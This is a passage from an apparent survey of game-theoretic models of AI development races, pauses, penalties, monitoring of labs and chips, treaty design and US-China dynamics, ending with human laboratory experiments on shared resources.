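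Repeating a game can also create a dilemma that a single round lacks. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a game in which two reckless players earn more per round than two careful ones, but the risk they build up over many rounds can leave them worse off.

### Keeping pace with safety

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can each choose any speed between zero and one at every moment. A firm's capability is the total of its past speeds, so a firm that pauses keeps what it has built. A safety threshold, which represents progress in alignment research or institutional readiness, rises at a constant speed g, more slowly than a racing firm's capability.

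A disaster can happen only while the more capable firm is above the threshold, and it ends both firms' profits for good. The hazard, meaning the rate at which disasters happen, stays the same or rises as that firm gets further above the threshold. Stopping does not remove the hazard at once, because a model that is already too capable stays dangerous until safety catches up. Until a disaster happens, each firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at a lower rate β with its rival's.

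Fudenberg and Koh compare two strategies, racing and pacing. Firms that race always go at full speed. Tied firms that pace go at full speed up to the safety threshold, then stay at the threshold as it rises at speed g. If they are somewhat above the threshold, they stop until it reaches them, but if they are far above it, they keep racing because waiting would take too long. When one firm is ahead under pacing, the follower races and the leader decides when to stop and let it catch up.

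Which of these is an equilibrium depends on the hazard. If the hazard is the same at every distance above the threshold, the results are as follows.

| Hazard | Is racing an equilibrium? | Is pacing an equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Yes | No |
| Between the two cutoffs | Yes | Yes |
| Above (1 − g)α | No | Yes |

If the hazard varies with distance, the same cutoffs apply to an "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would give a race from the threshold the same value as the varying hazard does.

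The lower cutoff is the growth in profits that both firms give up by slowing together. If the hazard is below this cutoff, the firms would rather race even if they acted as one. The upper cutoff is the growth in profits that a leader gives up by slowing alone, which is larger because the leader also loses business to its rival. If the hazard is above this cutoff, a leader would rather slow for a while even if its rival never does, so it is no longer an equilibrium for both firms to keep racing.

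Suppose α is 1 per year, β is 0.9 and g is 0.5. A firm that races for a year while its rival stands still multiplies its profits by 2.7, but if both race, each firm's profits grow by only about 10%. The cutoffs are at hazards of 5% and 50% a year. Both equilibria exist between these cutoffs, and both firms prefer the pacing equilibrium. The range is wide because most of what each firm gains by racing comes at the other's expense.

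In the middle range, a firm cannot bring about pacing just by slowing down first. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader that slows until its rival catches up, and then finds the rival still racing, gets 0.340 per unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.345 if it had raced from the start. This loss of less than 2% is enough to keep both firms racing if each expects the other to race.

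Faster progress in safety, a higher hazard and more patient firms all make pacing easier to sustain. But if the hazard rises steadily with distance, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as capability, so good safety research makes pacing possible but does not ensure it.

Fudenberg and Koh also check whether grim trigger, in which firms race after any departure from pacing, can do better than strategies that depend only on the present state. If the hazard never exceeds the upper cutoff, grim trigger can sustain permanent pacing exactly when both firms would be at least as well off pacing as racing, which is the same condition as before. They also prove that when the hazard is low and firms discount the future enough, every equilibrium starting from a tie at the threshold is a permanent race, so no other threat would sustain pacing either.

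### Models that rivals cannot see

The analysis so far assumes that each firm immediately sees the other's capability. But AI companies often use their best models internally before releasing them. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a deployment lag, L, during which a rival cannot see a new model. In this version, a model also earns profits and creates danger only after the firm deploys it.

A firm that secretly speeds up can now build a lead of L(1 − g) before anyone notices. Its rival then starts racing too, which stops the lead from growing but does not reduce it, because both firms move at full speed. If the effective hazard is below the lower cutoff, pacing fails for any lag. Between the two cutoffs, pacing survives only if the lag is short enough. Above the upper cutoff, it survives any lag, because a firm would not want to exceed the threshold even if nobody noticed. Racing is still a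 possible outcome however short the lag.

In the example with cutoffs at 5% and 50%, and with firms that discount future profits by 15% a year, Fudenberg and Koh's formula gives a longest tolerable lag of about eleven and a half months when the hazard is 10% a year, and about two and a half months when it is 6%. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show that even a short period of secrecy can undo a pause that is barely worthwhile for firms.

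Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal internal progress, for instance to evaluators who work inside the company. This seems to conflict with Armstrong and colleagues' finding that teams take more risks when they know each other's skill. But Armstrong's teams choose their level of care only once, so they can use what they know to cut corners but not to punish rivals.

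*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that cannot restart once they stop. If each sees the other stop immediately, both stop by the time the technology reaches a certain level, because the first to stop knows that its rival will see this and prefer to stop too. If detection is slow, the firm that stops first falls behind while the danger keeps growing. Below a certain speed of detection, there is an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain.

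Doubt about the rival's character has a similar effect. If each firm thinks the other is too likely to be a fanatic who will never stop, both always race to ruin. When trust is moderate, faster detection can at first make things worse, because it encourages each firm to wait for proof that the other has stopped. Once detection is fast enough, stopping early becomes an equilibrium again.

### Eighteen months or sixty-nine

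*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models how much faster competing labs go than they would under a shared rule. It covers the period between AI that can automate machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab puts 5% of its computing power into safety and chooses how to split the rest between making its models more capable and serving customers. The shared rule sets the same split for all labs, chosen to maximize their joint value.

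| | Research share | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two labs racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Three labs, prize does not reward speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

These figures come from an illustrative calibration and are not forecasts. The 18 months and the 75% are inputs that Gan took from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then set the strength of the competition so that three racing labs would choose a research share of 50%. The model produces the comparison with the other rows, and that comparison also depends on the inputs.

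The labs in Gan's model race for two reasons. A lab that finishes earlier is more likely to win a commercial prize, and because three labs share the hazard, each counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds. Gan measures the combined effect by how much an extra month of delay must reduce the total hazard before a lab will accept it. The required reduction is 0.25% under the common rule and 8.3% for a racing lab. Of that 8.3%, 7.5 percentage points come from the contest for the prize and 0.5 from the shared hazard.

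It is harder to say how much of the extra risk the contest and the shared hazard each cause, because they multiply each other's effects. Ending the contest before addressing the shared hazard removes 91% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. If labs already bear the full hazard of their own research, ending the contest removes only another 39% of the original gap. The average of the two figures is 65%. When Gan recalibrates the model to a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%, the average falls to 44%, and the shared hazard becomes the larger cause. Whether commercial rivalry causes most of the extra risk therefore depends on how dangerous one thinks the technology is.

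One lab's restraint reduces the risk much less than the common rule would. If one of the three labs adopts the 0.06% share, the other two slow from 50% to 35% and the risk falls from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction the rule would bring if it bound all three.

A voluntary promise to follow the rule would not hold in this model. By Gan's payoff formula, each lab is worth about 3.3 times as much under the common rule as in the race, but a lab that broke the rule alone would be worth about 1.7 times its value under the rule. The payoffs therefore satisfy T > R > P, as in a prisoner's dilemma. Gan's labs choose one research share for the whole period, so they cannot punish a lab that cheats. With monthly decisions and good monitoring, the same payoffs might support a pause.

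Gan finds that the labs would slow down without a speed limit if every lab published its capability findings immediately. All of them would then work from the same frontier, so no lab could get ahead and the contest would disappear. Each lab's research would also advance every lab's models, so each would bear the full hazard that its research added. The labs would then choose the same pace as under the common rule. However, real open-source releases come late and leave things out, and they can also be read by foreign rivals, which the model omits.

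Gan also applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the heads of six companies signed in September 2026. The accord covers safety controls and audits but not speed, so in the model each lab gains as much as before from going faster. If audits led every lab to raise its safety share from 5% to 25%, the labs would respond by raising their research share to 75%. The risk would fall to about 54%, compared with 4% under the same safety share and a common rule on speed. The model does not cover how well the audits would catch dangerous systems.

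### Racing at an expected loss

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan 2026, first circulated in December 2025) has the most pessimistic of these models. Two players race to deploy AGI, and the game ends when one of them does. Suppose deployment costs 10 and is safe 80% of the time. A safe deployment is worth 25 to the player who deploys first and nothing to the other, while each loses 100 in a disaster.

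| | Expected payoff |
|---|---|
| Deploy first | 0.8 × 25 − 0.2 × 100 − 10 = −10 |
| Let the rival deploy first | −0.2 × 100 = −20 |

A player that expects its rival to deploy should therefore deploy first, even though it expects a loss. Tan calls the range of prizes where this holds the "suicide region". In this example, it runs from 12.5, where going first becomes better than going second, to 37.5, where deployment breaks even.

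A worse disaster would not remove the incentive to go first. If the loss were 1,000 instead of 100, the payoffs would be −190 and −200, and going first would still be better by 10. The loss from disaster cancels out, as it does in RAND's model when the rival accelerates. But a worse disaster does raise the break-even point, here to 262.5, so the suicide region grows. Tan concludes that voluntary pauses are unlikely to work because they leave the payoffs unchanged, and that a limited disaster would not stop the race either.

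This conclusion goes further than the example supports, because the table leaves out a third possibility, in which nobody deploys and both players get 0. In the suicide region, deployment by definition brings an expected loss, so a player that was sure its rival would hold back would hold back too. With this option included, the suicide region is a stag hunt. Tan leaves it out deliberately, treating the rival's acceleration as a given because the race is already under way. The model therefore explains why players would keep racing at a loss, but not why they would break a pause that both were keeping.

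Tan accepts that reliable monitoring could calm the race if it showed that the rival was far from finishing. Near the end, a player that saw its rival about to win might rush out an unsafe system. This rush resembles the unraveling of a pause with a known end date, though it starts near the end and need not spread to earlier stages.

### Why the models disagree

Tan finds that greater danger does nothing to stop a race, while Fudenberg and Koh find that it makes pacing easier to sustain. Both can be right because they make different assumptions about the rival. Tan considers a player whose rival is about to deploy anyway. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that slows down can expect its rival to do the same, so slowing reduces the danger. Evidence that AI is more dangerous might therefore strengthen an existing pause but do little to start one.

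The models also differ in whether a firm can respond in time. Gan's labs never respond, so only a binding rule or complete openness slows them. Tan's players cannot respond because the first deployment decides the outcome. In Abraham and colleagues' repeated game and in Fudenberg and Koh's models, restraint can survive because the other side can act before cheating brings an advantage. Whether a real pause would hold depends on how long a cheating firm would need to gain a decisive lead, compared with how long its rivals would need to notice and catch up.

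None of these models gives that answer for real companies. Most have two players, and in Fudenberg and Koh's model the safety threshold rises at the same speed no matter how much the firms spend on raising it. A pause would be worth more to both firms than it is in their model if it freed researchers to work on safety, and less if an outsider kept racing.

### A pause that becomes harder to protect

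The time available to respond to cheating may also shrink during the pause. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading country and a follower six months behind that both stop improving their AI. Computing power keeps growing while they wait, so the later either country cheats, the faster it could advance. At the start of the pause, the follower would need 12 months of secret work to catch up with the leader. After one year it would need 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7.

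In Gan's example, T = 3.2, R = 2.5, P = 1.0 and S = 0.6. If a country catches its rival cheating in time, it restarts its own program, and the cheat gets P instead of T. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of getting caught in time reaches (T − R)/(T − P), or about 32%. The same ratio is the minimum discount factor under grim trigger, which is the least weight a firm must give to future payoffs to be deterred from cheating.

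A 32% chance of detection becomes harder to achieve over time, because cheating has to be detected ever more quickly. The countries must therefore monitor each other more and more closely, and at some point this costs more than the pause is worth to them. With Gan's illustrative numbers, that happens after 18.9 months. If monitoring cost half as much, the pause could last 31.8 months, and if it cost twice as much, the countries could not sustain a pause at all. Even while the agreement holds, a 32% chance of detection is only enough to make cheating unattractive, and a country that cheated anyway would escape detection about two times in three.

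## How penalties and monitoring change the choice

In the repeated games, firms punish a cheat by racing again. A fine can work even if firms decide only once, because it lowers the payoff from carrying on. Here *p* now stands for the chance that a defector gets caught, and F for how much getting caught reduces its payoff. Carrying on therefore lowers a firm's payoff by *p*F on average. If its rival pauses, the firm should pause too when *p*F is at least T − R. If its rival carries on, the threshold for pausing is P − S.

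With the basic payoffs (T = 5, R = 3, P = 1, S = 0), these thresholds are 2 and 1. If inspectors catch one defector in four, the fine F must be at least 8 to keep a firm from defecting when its rival pauses, and at least 4 when its rival defects. A fine of 12 makes the expected penalty 3, so pausing is better whatever the other firm does.

| | B pauses | B carries on |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
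| **A carries on** | 2, 0 | −2, −2 |

With a fine of 6, the expected penalty is 1.5. Racing is then still better than pausing if the rival pauses (3.5 against 3), but worse if the rival races (−0.5 against 0). One firm therefore races and risks the fine, while the other pauses.

In RAND's example with c = 10, the thresholds come in the opposite order, because T − R is 6 and P − S is 16. At a 25% chance of detection, a fine of 24 is enough to keep each country pausing if it expects the other to pause, but it takes a fine of 64 to make one country pause while the other races. A fine between 24 and 64 turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, so the countries still have to trust each other to pause.

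A larger fine can make up for weaker monitoring. With the basic payoffs, F must be at least 4 if inspectors catch half of all defectors, and at least 40 if they catch one in twenty. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that if the government were willing to impose harsh penalties, interviewing and protecting whistleblowers might be enough to check how companies use their computing power, though the group would still prefer auditors with extensive access.

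This trade stops working if inspectors make mistakes. Suppose they catch 5% of cheating firms but also wrongly accuse 3% of honest ones. Cheating then raises a firm's chance of a fine by only two percentage points, so the fine has to be 100 to deter cheating. An honest firm would lose 3 on average to false accusations, leaving it with 0, which is less than it would get with no agreement.

### Prizes that no fine can match

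A firm cannot pay a fine larger than what it has. If a firm has 20 to lose and a 25% chance of being caught, the largest possible expected penalty is 5, which deters cheating only if T is 8 or less. If T is 100, even certain detection is not enough, because the firm gains 97 by cheating and loses only 20.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was boasting of a $30 trillion total addressable market, the revenue it could earn if it won every possible customer. Suppose a firm thinks breaking a pause would raise its chance of winning a tenth of that market by one percentage point. That would add $30 billion to its expected revenue. Even if only a quarter of that were profit, the fine would have to be $30 billion to offset the $7.5 billion gain at a 25% chance of detection. A firm that did win might also be able to pay the fine easily, or have become too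 powerful for anyone to collect it.

Stopping a cheat works better than fining it, because a cheat that is stopped doesn't get the prize. In Gan's model of a pause between two countries, the chance of catching a cheat in time must be at least (T − R)/(T − P). If the cheat also pays a fine F, the requirement falls to (T − R)/(T − P + F). When the prize for cheating, T, is 100, a fine of 20 lowers the requirement from 98% to 82%. Both are demanding but possible.

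Gan also shows that stopping a cheat takes far more monitoring than deterring one. In the example where a 32% chance of detection is enough to deter, keeping a secret program's chance of success to 10% or less would take about six times as much monitoring, which is more than three times what either country would pay for. The most monitoring they would pay for would catch a cheat in time in about 49% of cases. A voluntary agreement could therefore deter a government that weighs its chances but fail to stop one that is determined to cheat.

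Denying a firm computing power can stop it from breaking a pause without anyone having to catch it at the last moment. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose tracking AI chips from the factory and forbidding anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities. The agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval for those between 10^22 and 10^24. A firm that wanted to cheat would have trouble getting enough chips. But better algorithms can produce more capable models from the same number of operations, so the proposal also restricts research, which is harder to monitor than chips.

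A bond avoids the problem of collecting a fine from a firm that has gone bankrupt or taken over the market, because each firm deposits money with a third party before the pause begins and loses it if it cheats. With the basic payoffs and a 25% chance of detection, the deposit would have to be 8. But a firm can't deposit more than it can raise, so bonds have the same upper limit as fines. If rivals stood to receive a forfeited bond, they would also have a reason to make false accusations.

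Another option is to reduce the prize. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) mentions the Windfall Clause, a proposal for sharing extraordinary AI profits more broadly, which would lower T rather than raise F. It also criticizes existing race models for focusing on winner-take-all cases. If several advanced AI systems coexisted instead, ordinary fines would deter more firms.

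### Who does the punishing

Punishing a cheat usually costs the punisher something, while every firm that kept the agreement benefits. Suppose one of five firms breaks a pause, and any of the other four can restore it at a cost of 1 to itself. A restored pause is worth 2 to each of them. A firm should punish the cheat if it is sure nobody else will, but it does better if another firm does it. Game theorists call this a volunteer's dilemma. If all four reason alike, each punishes with a probability of about 21%, and 40% of the time nobody does. With ten firms, the cheat goes unpunished 46% of the time.

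Deterrence weakens if the other firms don't punish every cheat that inspectors catch. If inspectors catch a quarter of cheats and the other firms let 40% of those off, the chance of punishment falls from 25% to 15%, and the smallest adequate penalty rises from 8 to about 13. People in laboratory experiments often pay to punish cheats, but company directors may be less willing to because they answer to shareholders.

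Rivals can retaliate without a court by racing again, but they may not want to, because this also hurts firms that did nothing wrong and makes a disaster more likely. The threat is therefore weakest when racing is most dangerous. In Gan's example, a country that resumes development after catching its rival recovers a strategic position worth 1.2 but loses 0.8 to extra spending and danger. If the country valued survival in itself more than three times as highly as the example assumes, it would lose more than it gained by resuming. It would then stay paused, and a rival that knew this could cheat safely.

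A private auditor has no stake in the race and loses nothing by reporting a violation. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) describes a "mutual auditor" that signs a separate agreement with each lab and tests all its frontier models for dangerous capabilities. Each lab would have to pause certain work if one of its own models or another lab's model failed. The auditor decides when a pause begins, so the labs don't have to accuse each other. But the auditor cannot make a lab obey, and a lab that was falling behind might be happy to fail a test that stopped everyone. The AI Futures Project also expects companies to pressure risk assessors to find their systems safe.

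The labs could sign a contract that sets what a lab owes if the auditor finds a violation, and a court could enforce it. However, a lawsuit can take longer than the race, competition law limits the penalties that rivals may agree on, and someone has to decide to sue. No one would have to make that decision if the contract released a bond automatically when the auditor reported a violation.

A state can inspect firms that never agreed to inspection, and it can fine them or shut down their data centers. Amodei wants the US government to have the power to block risky training. Taxpayers bear the cost of enforcement, so no lab has to volunteer to pay for it. But a state may use its power selectively. The AI Futures Project warns that rules based on risk assessments depend on an assessor's judgment, which a government could exploit to punish a company it disliked. It considers fixed rules on computing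 power safer in this respect, because they apply equally to every frontier company and make corruption easier to spot. A state also can't enforce its penalties abroad unless it persuades other countries to apply them.

### Punishing broken promises or all risk-taking

A regulator could penalize every developer that takes risks or only those that promised not to. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) compares these policies in an evolutionary model, in which players tend to copy whoever is doing well.

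Two developers race for a large prize over many rounds. A safe developer pays a small cost each round and moves at speed 1. An unsafe one pays nothing and moves at speed *s*, but if it wins, it may lose everything in a disaster. If the chance of disaster is below 1 − 1/*s*, two unsafe developers earn more than two safe ones because they finish sooner. If it is above 1 − 1/(3*s*), safe development spreads without any sanctions. Between these limits, both developers would earn more if both were safe, but unsafe development spreads anyway. With *s* = 1.5, this dilemma occurs when the chance of disaster is between 33% and 78%.

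Han and colleagues then let the developers pledge before the race to act safely. A pledge takes effect only if both developers make it. The model has five strategies.

| Strategy | Pledges? | If both have pledged | Otherwise | Punishes a broken pledge? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AS-in | Yes | Safe | Unsafe | No |
| AS-out | No | – | Safe | No |
| AU-in | Yes | Unsafe | Unsafe | No |
| AU-out | No | – | Unsafe | No |
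| PS | Yes | Safe | Unsafe | Yes |

Punishment slows both the cheater and the developer that imposes it. In a second version, an outside institution punishes instead, and the PS strategy disappears.

When the sanction applied to all unsafe development, and slowed the offender a lot but the punisher only a little, safe development became common even at low risks, where both developers would have earned more by taking chances. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation. With voluntary pledges, AU-out players, who take risks openly, prevailed at low risks. PS players prevailed in the lower part of the dilemma zone, and AS-out players at higher risks. Results were similar when an institution did the punishing. When punishing slowed the punisher as much as the cheat, some AU-in players, who pledge and then cheat, survived.

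Refusing to pledge brings no advantage in the dilemma zone because PS players race against anyone who refuses. This works well with two developers, but if one of ten refused, the nine willing firms would have to give up their pause, or at least threaten to.

In the model, punishment by the players themselves can also break down. AS-in players leave punishment to PS players. When nobody is cheating, both types earn the same, so AS-in players can gradually replace the punishers, and cheating then becomes advantageous again. An institution that always punishes avoids this problem.

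The finding about over-regulation depends heavily on who suffers from a disaster. In this model, a disaster destroys only the unsafe developer's own gains, so a 30% risk can count as socially desirable. If a disaster also harmed outsiders by nine times the value of the prize, the highest socially desirable risk would be about 3% instead of 33%. The argument for leaving open risk-takers alone is therefore reasonable for products that might fail and ruin their makers, but not for systems that might kill bystanders.

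The evolutionary model in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* supports the idea that a large enough risk to the developer can change its behavior. When unsafe development carried little risk for the developer, players who were always unsafe did best. When that risk was highest, the most successful strategy was to start safe and then respond to what the rival did. A penalty could raise the risk to the developer even if the technology did not.

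### Limiting a cheat's head start

Penalties matter less if a cheat cannot get far before its rivals respond. In *Part III* of a series on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, Aarne and Petrie (2025) examine how much of a head start an agreement can tolerate. A secure processor attached to each AI chip would provide the guarantees, and could prove to outsiders what the chip had and had not computed.

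In their model, two states each get 1 from keeping an agreement. If one defects, the other responds as soon as it finds out, and both race. The race ends in catastrophe with probability q, in which case both get 0. Otherwise the winner gets W and the loser gets 0. If the state that defected first wins with probability *h*, the agreement is stable when

W(1 − q)*h* < 1.

Aarne and Petrie use W = 1.5 and q = 10%, so the agreement is stable as long as *h* is below 74%. If the rival notices immediately, *h* is about 50%. The same formula gives the other limits below.

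| Value of winning (W) | q = 5% | q = 10% | q = 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 70% | 74% | 95% |
| 2 | 53% | 56% | 71% |
| 3 | 35% | 37% | 48% |

When winning is worth three times as much as the agreement, every limit is below 50%, so an even chance of winning is enough reason to defect even if detection is instant. Aarne and Petrie think a W of 1.5 is reasonable for states, which already have a lot to lose. A company that expected to go from being one of several competitors to owning the whole market might have a much higher W.

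The model also assigns losing to a rival a value of 0, no better than a catastrophe. Aarne and Petrie concede that this is unrealistic, since states would rather be conquered by people than destroyed by AI. If losing were worth 0.3, the limit would fall from 74% to about 68%.

The chips could also block forbidden computations instead of reporting them, but Aarne and Petrie think an agreement based on reporting would probably be more stable. If a state finds a way around the blocks, it can race ahead while its rival's chips remain locked. Under a reporting agreement, the rival can start racing as soon as it sees a violation. But reporting leaves both sides with large amounts of unrestricted computing power, so a collapse of the agreement could lead to a very sudden race.

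Inspecting chips also catches large violations more easily than small ones. Aarne and Petrie suggest taking apart and testing one chip in a thousand. If someone slipped 1,000 compromised chips into production, these tests would have a 63% chance of catching at least one. The chance would be only about 10% for 100 compromised chips, and more than 99% for 5,000. Such testing suits a pause on large training runs, which need thousands of chips. It is less useful for stopping a state from copying a finished model out of a protected data center, because one compromised device might be enough.

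### A fee on cooperation

*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) proposes a fee that labs would pay voluntarily. A Pigouvian tax charges people for the harm their activity does to others. The "matchmaker" would pair labs that could benefit from sharing data, computing power or research, take a fee from each deal, and spend it on making AI safe. A lab that dealt directly with another lab to avoid the fee would lose access to future deals.

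The deals make the labs faster, which leaves less time for safety research before they deploy their systems. The fee is meant to equal the expected damage from this lost time:

fee = λe^(−λτ) × 2(k − 1)/μ × D.

Here λ is the speed of safety research, τ is the time spent on it before deployment, k is the factor by which a deal multiplies the labs' value, μ is how fast their value grows anyway, and D is the damage from a disaster. In Kapelko's extension of Tan's model, the fees speed up safety research enough to eliminate the "suicide region", where labs race at an expected loss.

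Kapelko assumes that the benefit of a deal comfortably exceeds any reasonable fee, but the benefit and the full fee are both proportional to k − 1, so the fee grows as fast as the benefit. With λ = 0.2 per year, τ = 2 years and μ = 0.5 per year, the labs should accept the full fee only if their combined value exceeds about 0.54D. Two labs worth a trillion dollars each would turn down every deal if a disaster would do more than about $3.7 trillion of damage. The fee is therefore affordable for a moderate disaster but not for the kind that worries most people who want a pause. A lower fee would attract the labs but would not cover the danger their deals created.

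The fee also falls on deals rather than on racing, so a lab that races alone pays nothing. Losing access to future deals is a weak threat to a lab that expects to win without partners. Kapelko admits that some safety research also makes AI more capable. If too much of the money goes to such research, arranging more deals makes the race worse. Even when all the money goes to safety, doubling the number of deals shortens the time needed to close the suicide region by only about 29% if safety research starts from a low base. The design might be useful for funding safety research, but it gives labs little reason to pause.

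### Those who stay outside

So far, the penalties have applied mostly to firms or countries that joined an agreement and broke it. A party can avoid them by never joining. The economist Scott Barrett studied this problem in environmental treaties, since there is no world government to force countries to sign. He looked for self-enforcing agreements, which each party joins and keeps because that serves its own interest.

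A simple version of the theory uses five developers, like those in the pasture example. Suppose each gains 5 by carrying on and does 10 units of harm, spread evenly over all five. If *k* developers pause, each of them gets 2*k* − 5 compared with a race among all five, and each outsider gets 2*k*. Two developers would lose by pausing. With three, each member gets 1 and each outsider gets 6. No member leaves, because the other two would then start racing again, and no outsider joins, because its gain would fall from 6 to 3. The agreement therefore stops at three members, and the five developers together get 15 instead of the 25 they would get if all of them paused.

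Barrett similarly concluded that a self-enforcing treaty usually attracts few members when cooperation would achieve a lot, and that a treaty with many members often achieves little more than they would have achieved without it.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, avoided this outcome partly by banning members from trading those chemicals, and some products containing them, with countries that had not joined. An outsider therefore lost more as more countries joined. In the example of five developers, suppose each member's refusal to trade lowers an outsider's payoff by 0.8. With three members, an outsider still prefers to stay out. With four, the remaining developer gets 8 − 3.2 = 4.8 by staying out and 5 by joining, so it joins, and after that nobody wants to leave.

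An agreement of this kind has a tipping point, and one rule helped the Protocol get past it. The Protocol would take effect only after at least 11 countries, accounting for two-thirds of world consumption, had ratified it. The threat to restrict trade was also believable, because members had their own reason to carry it out. Otherwise, factories could have moved to countries outside the treaty and sold the chemicals back to members. A fund set up in the early 1990s helped poorer countries pay for substitutes. Every country in the United Nations eventually joined.

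Ozone was an easier problem than AI in some ways. Chemical companies found substitutes they could sell, and a country that kept using the old chemicals did not gain power over others. For AI, the nearest equivalent to the ozone trade restrictions is probably restricting access to advanced chips, because no country has a complete supply chain for making them. The agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues would offer members security and access to AI infrastructure, and would use economic sanctions against countries that refused to join.

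### Would a pause in America help China?

China is the most important country that might stay outside an American pause. On December 6, 2026, Amodei wrote that the US industry should pause only as part of a global move that included China. He called the chances of China joining "very low" but said "we should try", according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026). *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026) reports that he also wanted the freeze to be verifiable.

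One reply is that the United States could stop for a while and still be ahead. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead at four to eight months but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American development halted. Much of China's progress comes from training on the outputs of American models and using algorithms discovered in the United States, and this help would run out. Scher and colleagues think an American pause would gain only about six months.

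Gan's formula for catching up shows why these estimates can differ. Suppose the follower is six months behind and has been keeping pace. If *u* is the ratio of its progress from copying to its progress from its own research, it catches up with a leader that has stopped after

6 × (1 + *u*) ln(1 + *u*)/*u* months.

America could safely pause for six months if none of Chinese companies' progress comes from copying American ones, about eight months if half does, and about twelve if four-fifths does. People who disagree about how long America could safely pause therefore disagree largely about how much Chinese companies depend on American ones.

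In Gan's model, a 12-month pause by the leader alone lowers the chance of a global catastrophe from 80% to 29%, and a joint pause of the same length lowers it only slightly further, to 27%. But the leader uses up its entire lead in that year, so it could not keep pausing alone. A joint pause could last longer, and 24 months of it would lower the chance to 7%. These figures assume that the danger ends when the first country reaches the most advanced stage, perhaps because that country then protects everyone else. If the danger lasts until both countries get there, a 24-month joint pause barely helps, leaving the chance at 79%.

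How a country slows down also matters when its rival is racing. The AI Futures Project favors a monthly limit on risk. Another of its options would let companies use only models at least nine months old for AI research. In Gan's calibration, both kinds of rule reduce the danger from the leader's own AI but raise the danger to the world. They cause most of the delay late in the race, when AI systems are very capable and the follower can catch up. The AI Futures Project also proposes requiring companies to use a minimum share of their computing power for customers and safety, which spreads the delay more evenly.

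Racing might not keep China behind. The AI Futures Project points out that American companies' security is far too weak to keep out a foreign government, so China could steal a powerful model soon after an American company built it. Slowing down while improving security could give the United States a larger lead when it matters most.

A pause might also change what China does. Lifland's *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) argues that the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible, to buy time and to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China seemed determined to race whatever happened, American companies would resume, but as slowly as they could without losing. This is a sensible way to find out whether China is in a stag hunt, and the fallback limits the damage if it isn't. But China may not interpret the signal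 as intended. In September, it dismissed the American calls for pacing as a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*.

Lifland thinks that making the risks very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, and reads Amodei as believing that an American slowdown might be enough without China. If Lifland is right, an agreement has to include China from the start. Trade restrictions brought reluctant countries into the Montreal Protocol after most of the large producers and consumers had joined, whereas an American pause would start without the second-largest AI power. Even a pact between the United States and China would need a way to restrain everyone else, because Scher and colleagues expect the next-closest developer to catch up within a couple of years.

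## Laboratory experiments with people and AI models

In the models above, a promise with no penalty for breaking it does nothing to solve a prisoner's dilemma. Experimenters have tested this by having people play these games for real money. People keep their promises far more often than the models predict, though less often when breaking them pays more.

### Talk and fines in a shared resource

Thomas Hobbes wrote that "covenants, without the sword, are but words". *Covenants with and without a Sword* (Ostrom, Walker and Gardner, 1992) tested this by comparing groups that could only talk, groups that could only punish, and groups that could do both. The figures below come from *Coping with Tragedies of the Commons* (1998), in which Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who later won the Nobel Prize in economics, summarized the results of these and related experiments.

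Eight players received tokens each round and divided them between a private investment and a shared pool, which worked like a fishery. A token in the private investment always paid 5 cents. A token in the pool paid 23 cents minus a quarter of a cent for every token the whole group had put there. The group gained most with 36 tokens in the pool, when each paid 14 cents. But a player who added one more would still gain, because the other seven bore most of the drop in returns. In equilibrium, the group would put in 64 tokens and get only about 40% of the possible gain. Beyond 72 tokens, each token in the pool paid less than one in the private investment.

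Players who could not talk did about as badly as the theory predicts, or worse. Groups whose members had 10 tokens each got 37% of the possible gain. Groups whose members had 25 tokens each could do more damage, and they ended up slightly worse off than if nobody had used the pool.

The experimenters then let groups talk face to face before every round. Choices stayed anonymous, and players learned only the group's total. Groups with 10 tokens each got nearly 100% of the possible gain, and players broke their agreements on 19 of 368 occasions. Groups with 25 tokens each had the following results.

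| What the players could do | Share of possible gain | Agreements broken |
|---|---|---|
| Neither talk nor fine | −3% | – |
| Talk before every round | 62% | 13% |
| Fine each other, without talking | 39% before costs | – |
| Talk once, then fine each other | 85% before costs, 69% after | – |
| Set their own limit and fines | 93% | 4% |
| Same option, but no agreement on fines | 56% | 42% |

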